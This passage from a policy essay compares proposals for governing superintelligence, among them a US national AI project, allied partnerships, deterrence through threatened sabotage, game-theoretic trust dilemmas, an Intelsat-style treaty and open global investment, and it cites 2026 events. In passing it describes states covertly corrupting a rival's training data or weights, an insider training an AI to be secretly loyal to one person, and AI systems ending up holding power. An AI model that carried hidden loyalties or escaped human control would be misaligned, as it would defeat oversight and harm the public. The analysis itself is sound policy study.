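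| Situational Awareness, wider offer | The same countries | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack | Their own superintelligence projects; some uses with military potential | No date; for China, once the US is clearly winning | Nothing, beyond the harm a rival can still do |
| USCC recommendation | The US government and its contractors | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | No such stage | Nothing |
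| Amodei's entente | Democracies, with companies building the AI | A growing share of benefits | Competing with the coalition; opposition to its promotion of democracy | As countries join | The coalition's need for supporters |
| Belfield's partnership and agency | The US in charge, with allied governments and companies | Allies get models; certified states get chips; rivals get monitoring data | Money and chips from allies; inspected regulation from the rest | Allies from the pilot; rivals last, though the agency can start earlier | Allies leaving; control of the chip supply |
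| US National Project, in Barnett and Scher | The US, possibly with foreign projects absorbed | Possibly benefits, to placate them | Independent frontier AI | Unsettled | Sabotage, war, or the project's own alarm |
| *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | The US government and one leading company | China gets a treaty | AI outside the treaty and, in the end, Communist rule | 2028, after the US has pulled ahead | The threat of war |

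### Control, benefits and goodwill

Under most of these proposals, the leader would share AI's benefits with other countries but keep control. Aschenbrenner's wider offer and Amodei's entente would both give outsiders medicines, growth and perhaps protection, while the leader decides what to build and whether to keep supplying them. The USCC recommendation offers other countries neither benefits nor control.

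Aschenbrenner's inner pact would share control if it copied the consent clause from the Quebec Agreement, but he doesn't commit to that. Belfield's proposal would share some control. Allies would help set the terms before they joined, and he suggests that the international agency could oversee the partnership, including the transfer of weights to other countries. Letting an inspector look inside the leader's own project is a bigger concession than anything Aschenbrenner offers outsiders, though the inspector couldn't stop a training run.

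Belfield proposes chips that cannot start a frontier training run until several parties have each approved it cryptographically, which he likens to distributing a veto. He intends them to discourage smuggling, but they could also make a promise to allies binding. If Washington gave Britain, Japan and the Netherlands some of the keys to its own cluster, it would need their consent for frontier runs there even if an American president broke his word. Nobody has yet built this into leading chips, and Belfield expects the research to take time. Washington might also refuse, since allies with keys could delay its most important defense program. Even so, the proposal shows how a leading country could bind itself early, while it still needs its allies.

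Allies could also put pressure on Washington through what they supply. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Belfield imagines that allies whom Washington shut out could start a rival project with the Dutch and Taiwanese companies, researchers from Britain and Canada, cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, and European money. The European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He doubts the allies would succeed, mainly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China, but the threat might still win them better terms.

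This leverage would last as long as each new generation of AI needed a new generation of foreign chips, which Belfield estimates happens every year or two. Superintelligence could end it by working out how to make the chips at home. Allies would therefore want their rights written down early, in a form that a president couldn't later cancel, but Aschenbrenner's plan leaves the details of the coalition still to be worked out.

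In Barnett and Scher's account, the National Project might share power if its leaders discovered that they couldn't control what they were building. They could then switch to an international halt on frontier AI. If the project had already absorbed the American labs, there would be fewer developers to stop, and the tools for protecting a lead, such as export controls and strict security for model weights, would also help enforce a halt. Instead of building superintelligence, the project could work on ways to check that other countries had stopped. After that, the world might develop advanced AI slowly in a joint scientific program that shared the benefits with other countries on more equal terms.

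Barnett and Scher don't count on any of this. A project that is racing has little time to notice danger, and the people running it "may have to give it up". They rate the National Project's risks of lost control, war and a permanent bad regime as high, and only its risk of misuse as low. Their rating for lost control rests on the view that superintelligence is very hard to control, which many AI developers would dispute. Someone who rejects that view could still share their worry about war and a permanent bad regime.

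MIRI's *Summary*, which describes the world as of April 2026, still calls a National Project too dangerous. It argues that a halt would carry a more severe risk of locking in authoritarian rule if it followed a National Project, because one party would by then hold a unilateral advantage. MIRI wants countries to first work together to build the means of halting. It adds that a US victory wouldn't last anyway, because the AI systems would end up with the power, leaving an American government with nothing to share.

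In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a follow-up to his 2024 essay, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to give them. He is writing about humanity as a whole and is not withdrawing his proposed entente, but his doubt applies to the members of that coalition as much as to anyone.

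## The case that a national project hardens rivalry

Aschenbrenner treats China's effort as more or less fixed. He thinks China will race and spy whatever Washington does, so the United States should get far enough ahead to set the terms. Opponents of a national project think Chinese leaders would react to the project itself, and that their reaction would shrink the American lead and make any later negotiation harder.

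### What a rival can do about a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses as its example the Manhattan-style program proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The paper describes a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has obtained through the Defense Production Act. Satellites could easily watch the compound, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The project would aim for what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, meaning enough power to leave every rival at its mercy.

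They think Beijing would fear that the Americans would either lose control of their AI, endangering China along with everyone else, or keep control and become an overwhelmingly stronger enemy. So, they write, "China would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates".

China could speed up its own program, steal from the American one, or disable it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe disabling it as a series of escalating steps. Spies first find out what to target. Insiders or hackers then secretly corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at the data centers, then threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may never be sure it happened, since training runs are unpredictable even without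 interference. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will restrain every state that might try for a monopoly. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Two of its three authors made their careers in tech, and the policy they recommend is light regulation of private companies, so their hostility to nationalization isn't surprising. The prediction about sabotage is still plausible. As they point out, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which suggests that governments consider such attacks more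 readily than they carry them out.

Their argument also leaves room for an agreement. A government that can credibly threaten to disable a project can demand to inspect it, and they hope a stalemate would eventually lead to slow, internationally supervised work on superintelligence. A country that tries to gain a monopoly would upset that stalemate.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford, start from two assumptions that they attribute to people who want to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts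 these assumptions, which they don't themselves defend, should expect the race to go badly, because a country would have to get past three barriers to win it: war, loss of control of the AI, and the concentration of power at home.

The first concern is war. If superintelligence would make Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons useless, those governments would have to attack before it exists to keep their deterrent. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gamble that Washington wouldn't respond with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up fighting, though players in a game don't face the real consequences of starting a war.

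Better security doesn't solve the problem of rivalry. If China can steal the project's work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Theft may not ease the rivalry either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a foreign power steals the weights of an American model and sets off a sprint in AI development.

Katzke and Futerman find three ways for a project to avoid a serious risk of war:

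- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The project stays hidden. They doubt that it could, given the data centers, the electricity and the researchers it would need.
- China believes it has a good chance of winning. That requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The last of these is awkward for Aschenbrenner, whose plan depends on a long lead. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a rival that fell far behind would have reason to attack while it still could. A longer lead would give the leader more room to work on safety, but it would also strengthen the rival's motive to attack.

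Loss of control is a barrier because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the resulting AI. The paper takes no position on how likely this failure is, but it shows how a rational government could accept an appalling risk. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. For comparison, Hendrycks and his co-authors note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million.

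The remaining barrier is domestic. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower everyone at home, and a race would have given it to them quickly and in secret, without any public say. Katzke and Futerman worry about what this would do to American democracy, but it should worry other countries too. If Washington had promised to share its AI, the promise would now depend on a few people whom neither courts nor Congress could force to keep it.

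### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. People who regard a race as inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The table gives one government's payoffs, with higher numbers better. The other government's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

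| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds back | 4 | 1 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be this government's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* is one half, so the government will race if *q* is higher than that.

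Suppose Beijing and Washington each put the chance that the other will race at 0.4. Holding back has an expected value of 2.8 for each of them and racing 2.6, so both hold back and get 4. Then Washington announces a national project, and Beijing's estimate rises to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.2 to Beijing and racing 2.4, so Beijing races. Washington notices and races as well, even if it started the project only to protect the labs from spies. Both get 2, although neither government has become more aggressive or changed its goals.

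How far an announcement moves the estimate depends on what it reveals. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability that a government means to race from 0.4 to 0.6 requires an announcement 2.25 times as likely to come from a government that does as from one that doesn't. The USCC's program would easily meet that threshold. A civilian agency that guarded model weights and admitted foreign inspectors might not, because a government with no wish to race could want one too. This supports Chessen and Martell's advice to present any AGI program as a peaceful scientific endeavor, provided that it is one.

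The result also depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assign 10 if both governments hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. With those payoffs, a government should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89 percent likely to race. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, especially since they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. But the same payoffs weaken the case against a national project. If both governments thought a race was that dangerous, an announcement that raised Beijing's estimate of the chance that its rival would race from 40 to 60 percent wouldn't start one.

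If the payoff for racing alone in the first table rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, which is always one point more than holding back. A government then does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security in the AI race as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety loses ground if the other doesn't. The paper assumes that governments treat defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. A government that sees the dangers this way, or that is confident it can control whatever it builds, will want to be the only one racing.

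A national project therefore does the most harm when Beijing would like both sides to hold back but isn't sure that Washington will, because the project can then push Beijing into racing. If Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race anyway. If it is as frightened as Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply, it will hold back unless strongly provoked. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, though, a project could make things worse, because real governments choose how fast to race and how much risk to run, while the table includes only racing and holding back.

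### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark thinks the payoff from racing alone would be far lower than 3. His 2024 essay against the entente, *The Hopium Wars*, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considers the AI race a suicide race because he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China is almost certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

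His alternative starts with domestic rules rather than a treaty. The United States and China would each adopt binding safety standards for AI, as they already have for medicines and aircraft, because neither government wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. They would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as they could. AGI would have to wait until someone showed it was safe. The two countries would then have a reason to harmonize their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

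The prediction that China would follow the West holds only if Chinese leaders don't share Tegmark's view of the danger, at least not yet. If they believed that the winner of the race would die with the loser, an American project would give them no reason to race, but plenty of reason to sabotage it or plead for a halt. Tegmark could fairly reply that governments often misjudge dangers, and that a race is a bad time to correct those mistakes.

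He objects to Amodei's plan of "scaling quickly" to win, so his objection would apply equally to a private race that Washington encouraged.

### Why a project would be hard to stop

A national project could also harden rivalry from the American side. Suppose Congress funds a program to beat China and, three years later, its scientists recommend a six-month pause. The pause would help China catch up, which Congress funded the program to prevent, and any senator could object on those grounds. A safety regulator could order the same pause without contradicting its purpose.

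Trump has already argued much as that senator might. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down, and Trump called efforts to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy", as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. He wrote that only China was happy about it. Trump had no national project to defend, and a president who had paid for one would presumably be more reluctant to pause.

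Voter opposition might make a national project easier to stop than its critics fear. Republicans did badly in the November midterm elections, and according to The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom* (2026), a backlash against energy-hungry data centers contributed to the Democrats' victory. However, local anger about electricity doesn't necessarily mean support for a deal with Beijing.

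Money creates another interest in continuing the race. The USCC's program would run through contracts with companies, as the atomic bomb and moon landing programs did, one of its commissioners told Axios. Companies that profit from a race will lobby to keep it going, and so will the places that host their data centers. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of a race already justifies enormous investments and lets companies shape the policies that apply to them. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure venture that technology companies back and Trump endorsed.

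Stargate is an imperfect example for critics of nationalization, because companies formed that interest without a national project, and regulated private labs would have lobbyists too. Under a national project, however, the government paying the contractors would also decide whether their work was safe enough to continue.

### Is China racing already?

Supporters of a national project can reply that it can't provoke a race that is already under way. In the first game, if *q* is close to 1, a government gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back.

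When the USCC made its recommendation, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was "threadbare". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if China isn't planning to build AGI rapidly, the United States has no urgent need to race for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an American narrative that the race has already begun. This belief risks being self-fulfilling, because in a trust dilemma a government wrongly convinced that a race has begun will race and so start one.

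By 2026 the Chinese state clearly wanted to catch up. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a top official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he is pushing for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Researchers at leading Chinese labs say they trail the Americans by months or more, and some regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem. Neither they nor their regulators intend to slow down.

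None of this amounts to a Chinese crash program to build AGI. A country can want better chips and models for its factories, army and censors without staking everything on superintelligence. Even if a race is already under way, it could still speed up. Chessen and Martell think a Manhattan-style contest would suit China, which is good at the huge construction projects that AI now requires. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and it has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, but it can partly make up for that by using older ones in large numbers.

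Chinese officials take loss of control seriously enough to write about it. The 2025 edition of the cyberspace regulator's safety framework warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition added that AI is increasingly capable of deception. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". These statements fit a trust dilemma, but Beijing's policy of full speed ahead looks more like the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 5. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in People Matters' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, suggests the same of the United States. If even one government has those payoffs, the other will expect it to race and will race as well.

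Beijing's view might change as its labs catch up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Mint that people at American labs may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones, because American AI is more advanced.

### How private labs look from Beijing

Supporters of a national project can also reply that private American labs may look just as threatening. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, financed by some of the world's most powerful corporations. A Chinese intelligence analyst who reads about the labs' classified work for the Pentagon might not be much reassured that the labs are privately owned.

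Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay supports this case. Amodei, who runs a private company, was asking his industry to slow down. He wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted Washington to keep denying China the most advanced chips and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Commerce Ministry also criticized it, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

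The two countries were also already arguing about theft. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, which means training a system on another system's outputs to copy its abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Critics expect a national project to provoke that accusation, but Beijing was already making it against private companies and US export controls.

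In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI from "hostile actors", without naming China. The next day Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" and called AI a shared asset of humanity (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). She had said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026).

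Beijing reacted much more mildly when the Trump administration began to call AI "super intelligence", a name that might have sounded like a bid for supremacy. The Foreign Ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation" and that Trump and Xi had discussed AI in depth, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Some Chinese social media users mocked Trump's AI drive by comparing it to Mao's Great Leap Forward, with "communes of 10,000 GPUs".

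Official statements are a poor guide to what leaders privately fear, and a ministry has reasons to be polite around a summit. Still, the angriest official statements in 2026 were about exclusion from chips, supply chains or alliances. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told People Matters that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. If Washington wants Chinese cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Her question would also apply under a regulated private industry if the export controls stayed. And the resentment hasn't prevented small agreements, such as the one Trump and Xi reached on military AI in the same month as the declaration.

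This evidence suggests that critics of a national project overstate how much ownership matters, while its supporters understate how much exclusion matters. It can't show how Beijing would react to a national project, because Washington hasn't started one. A classified program with orders to win would add military command and secrecy to a rivalry that already has export controls and spying. Companies sell many of their models to the public, so outsiders can judge roughly how good they are. With a secret project, Chinese planners would have to guess. The last time a rival faced a real American monopoly was after Hiroshima, when Stalin ordered the Soviet bomb program to speed up.

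## The case for international terms from the start, or no national project at all

Aschenbrenner expects a national project to win the United States time, while his critics expect it to make China race harder. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought doubt that anyone knows enough to say which effect would be larger. Their research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025), compares one merged project with several competing ones. They write, "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be," and still call the revised note rough.

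Other writers would skip the national stage, either by settling international terms before AGI exists or by leaving development to companies.

### Would a merger lengthen the lead?

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a longer American lead would leave more time to pause, and that pooling the Western labs' chips should lengthen it. But they list reasons why the lead might shrink again. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer teams trying different approaches it might have fewer good ideas. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even if the lead did grow, a project built to beat China might be politically hard to pause.

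Merging the labs into one project could also make security either better or worse. Each project has its own security system, so having fewer projects would remove some weak points. But other weak points increase with the number of people and buildings, so a project much larger than the labs it replaced could give thieves more ways in. The government would probably guard a single project better, but China would also try harder to steal from it. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to protect the weights more against less capable thieves than against China.

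Their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. They also think it would do less good at home than it first appears, because regulation could restrain the American companies and competition sometimes helps safety. Companies check one another's systems, for instance, and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

They say they could be wrong if China can't get enough computing power to speed up much. The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive because China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of electricity.

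### Who could make the project share?

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competing project in the West, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. An insider could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems. A company releases a strong model partly because a competitor will if it doesn't, whereas a monopoly can keep its model to itself and leave everyone else further behind.

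The designers of a project could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition because whoever ran the project could drop them, while competing companies have to sell to survive.

They worry mostly about a coup in the United States and a less pluralistic world, but their argument applies just as well to a promise to share power later. By the time that promise came due, the project would have absorbed the companies that might have undercut it, and foreign customers would have no other Western supplier.

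Several private companies could also end up with an alarming amount of power. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thinks it is 50 percent might accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for more time. They acknowledge this, and they think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well either arrangement is set up. For example, a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass models slightly behind its best to private companies. Several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

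### Is a single project inevitable?

If a merger is coming anyway, the only useful question is how to run it well. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but they reject the claim that a merger is inevitable and answer three arguments for it.

The cost of training would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to the single developer some people expect. Suppose a frontier system costs $400 billion to train and the market for it is worth $1 trillion. Two companies could each spend $400 billion, take half the market, and make a $100 billion profit. In general, there is room for a second company as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training one system.

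Others expect one developer to automate AI research, pull ahead of the rest and eventually dominate them. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously, but think governments could prevent it with outside oversight and rules about sharing. For example, a law could require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

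The remaining argument is that a technology this important to national security has to end up under government control. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can be heavily involved as a customer or partner. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, which governments mostly buy from private industry, keeping secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state controls. Which pattern AGI follows depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest it may take fairly little. But Washington responded only with a voluntary accord, which is some evidence that Hadshar and Davidson are right about what governments do.

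### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer opposes government control for reasons that have little to do with China's reaction. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He criticizes Senator Sanders's plan, which Cato Institute (2026) describes as a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful.

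Thierer argues that officials would choose which companies and ideas succeed, and that companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate airline routes and fares. President Jimmy Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn, who concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers. Thierer also fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would use it to control what their models tell people. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

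He doesn't discuss sharing power with other countries, and he wants the United States to stay ahead in what he calls a global race. If he got his way, there would be no national project to hand over, but foreign governments would have no say in American AI beyond deciding what to buy and how to regulate it at home. His argument is useful here mainly as evidence of how Washington behaves once it has a say in a company.

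### A treaty before AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill, also of Forethought, wants several governments to own the project from the beginning. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The original Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium, based in Washington, that built a global satellite communications network. Its members held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their contributions.

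The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the largest models (at first, those using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations) without the organization's approval. The shares would be divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
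|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Countries in good standing are those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. These countries would get a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut other countries out of trade in AI.

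The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, that means the United States and at least five others, so any four allies could block a decision. The founders' agreement matters because companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The draft treaty includes only the two-thirds vote, so the allies would want to add the founders' agreement before signing.

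MacAskill's plan adds other safeguards to voting. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece, so nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. In Belfield's partnership, by contrast, Washington would probably make the decisions, and allies could complain or leave.

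This would largely avoid a later handover, since the allies would already hold their votes and their pieces of the weights when AGI arrived. But the treaty is interim, and the members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the United States had become much stronger by then, it would have much more bargaining power.

MacAskill tries to make room for China. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for Beijing to join, and his treaty invites "Chinese Taipei", the name Beijing tolerates. But even if China bought all the shares on sale, 23 percent of the total, it couldn't block a major decision, because blocking one would take more than a third of the votes. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of everyone else. To Beijing,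 it could easily look like an American crash program with eight allies helping to pay for it. MacAskill says he didn't include China as a founder because he presumes Washington wouldn't accept it.

### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government rules, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model, and that nationalization would be a step away from it.

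His main worry about the companies is that a government will seize them or tax away their value once they become enormously rich. He wants Washington to promise not to do this, ideally in laws and treaties, and he wants the companies to put some of their data centers and model weights abroad. Several foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centers, which would stop running unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. The threshold could be set so that shutting the company down would take two-thirds of the countries rather than any one of them.

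Wide ownership is itself a protection, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government broke the rules. Bostrom hopes it would also give rivals an alternative to racing or sabotage. A foreign government could buy its stake now, without waiting for a handover.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, citing the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a part, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. The gap is small, and it depends on AI shares being spread about as widely as shares in general. Most of the leading AI developers were still private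 companies when he wrote, and he doubts that they could easily sell shares to the public.

Buying shares might also bring very little control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy B and C. If a company has 990 class A shares and 10 class C shares, the class C owners have 1 percent of the shares and 91 percent of the votes, so China could own all the class A shares and still be outvoted on every decision.

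Bostrom acknowledges that his plan has limits. Washington might restrict sales of the best AI on security grounds, and could keep its export controls on chips. He says a stake in American companies is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though it might reduce their urgency or scale. China might also be more willing to shut down its labs for a project run by governments than for an American corporation.

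There is also some recent evidence of how Washington treats foreign investors. Thierer points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in the partnership between U.S. Steel and Japan's Nippon Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Nippon Steel is from a close ally, and the dispute was only about a steel plant. A Chinese state fund with shares in a company close to superintelligence would have much more reason to worry about interference.

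### What Altman told OpenAI's staff

In mid-October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three ways the AI race might end. Antena 3 and some other outlets called this a memo, but the original report, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, says he told staff, and Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) says he spoke at an internal meeting.

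The first was an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. Altman favored it, and OpenAI had publicly proposed something similar in 2023. The second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main labs into one organization modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or have them work through such an organization. The organization would supply models to the participating countries.

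In the third of Altman's endgames, one company builds AI that improves itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and cuts off its rivals' computing power, or "melts everyone else's GPUs". He called this the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The name is odd, since Yudkowsky has warned that AI could kill everyone and called in 2023 for a halt to frontier development. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

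None of the three has a national stage. The third resembles the plan to nationalize first, except that a company takes the place of the country and doesn't offer to share at the end. Altman would presumably object to a government doing the same.

This is a leaked account of a talk, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) attributes it to two people familiar with the meeting. The company plans to decide within a year which path to promote, and Altman told staff that OpenAI couldn't let itself lose ground to competitors in the meantime. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but in October they were still arguing about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Meta and Nvidia oppose it. If five American companies can't agree on a testing body,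 agreeing on an agency that includes China will be much harder.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Bostrom would both settle the terms before anyone has AGI. A common argument is that a country unsure whether it will win has a reason to make the terms fair to the loser.

Suppose the United States and China are competing for a prize worth 100, and the dangers of racing destroy a fifth of the prize's value on average. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 40 to each of them. An agreement to split the prize equally is worth 50 to each, so both should sign it.

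Now suppose both governments put the American chance of winning at 80 percent. Racing is worth 64 to Washington and 16 to Beijing. Washington would refuse an equal split, but a deal that gave it 70 and China 30 would leave both better off. So an agreement is still possible when one side has a clear lead, though not on equal terms.

Disagreement about who is ahead can rule out a deal. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 56 to each, and 100 cannot be divided to give both that much. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 125 percent. Early in a race, few results exist to correct either side's optimism, so it may be a bad time to count on both sides making modest estimates.

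The usual reply to MacAskill and Bostrom is that the United States won't agree to international terms while it is ahead. Events in 2026 mostly support this. Researchers at the leading Chinese labs say their labs trail the American ones, and Trump has ruled out global regulation that might restrain AI. MacAskill already assumes that an equal split is out of reach, since his terms give the United States 52 percent. Bostrom considers the prospect of both powers closing their own projects for a joint one "quite remote".

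But a leading country can have reasons to sign. If Washington expected its chance of winning to fall from 80 percent to 50, it would get better terms now than later. MacAskill adds that the allies could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee the United States first access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". He admits that many of these demands are far from likely today.

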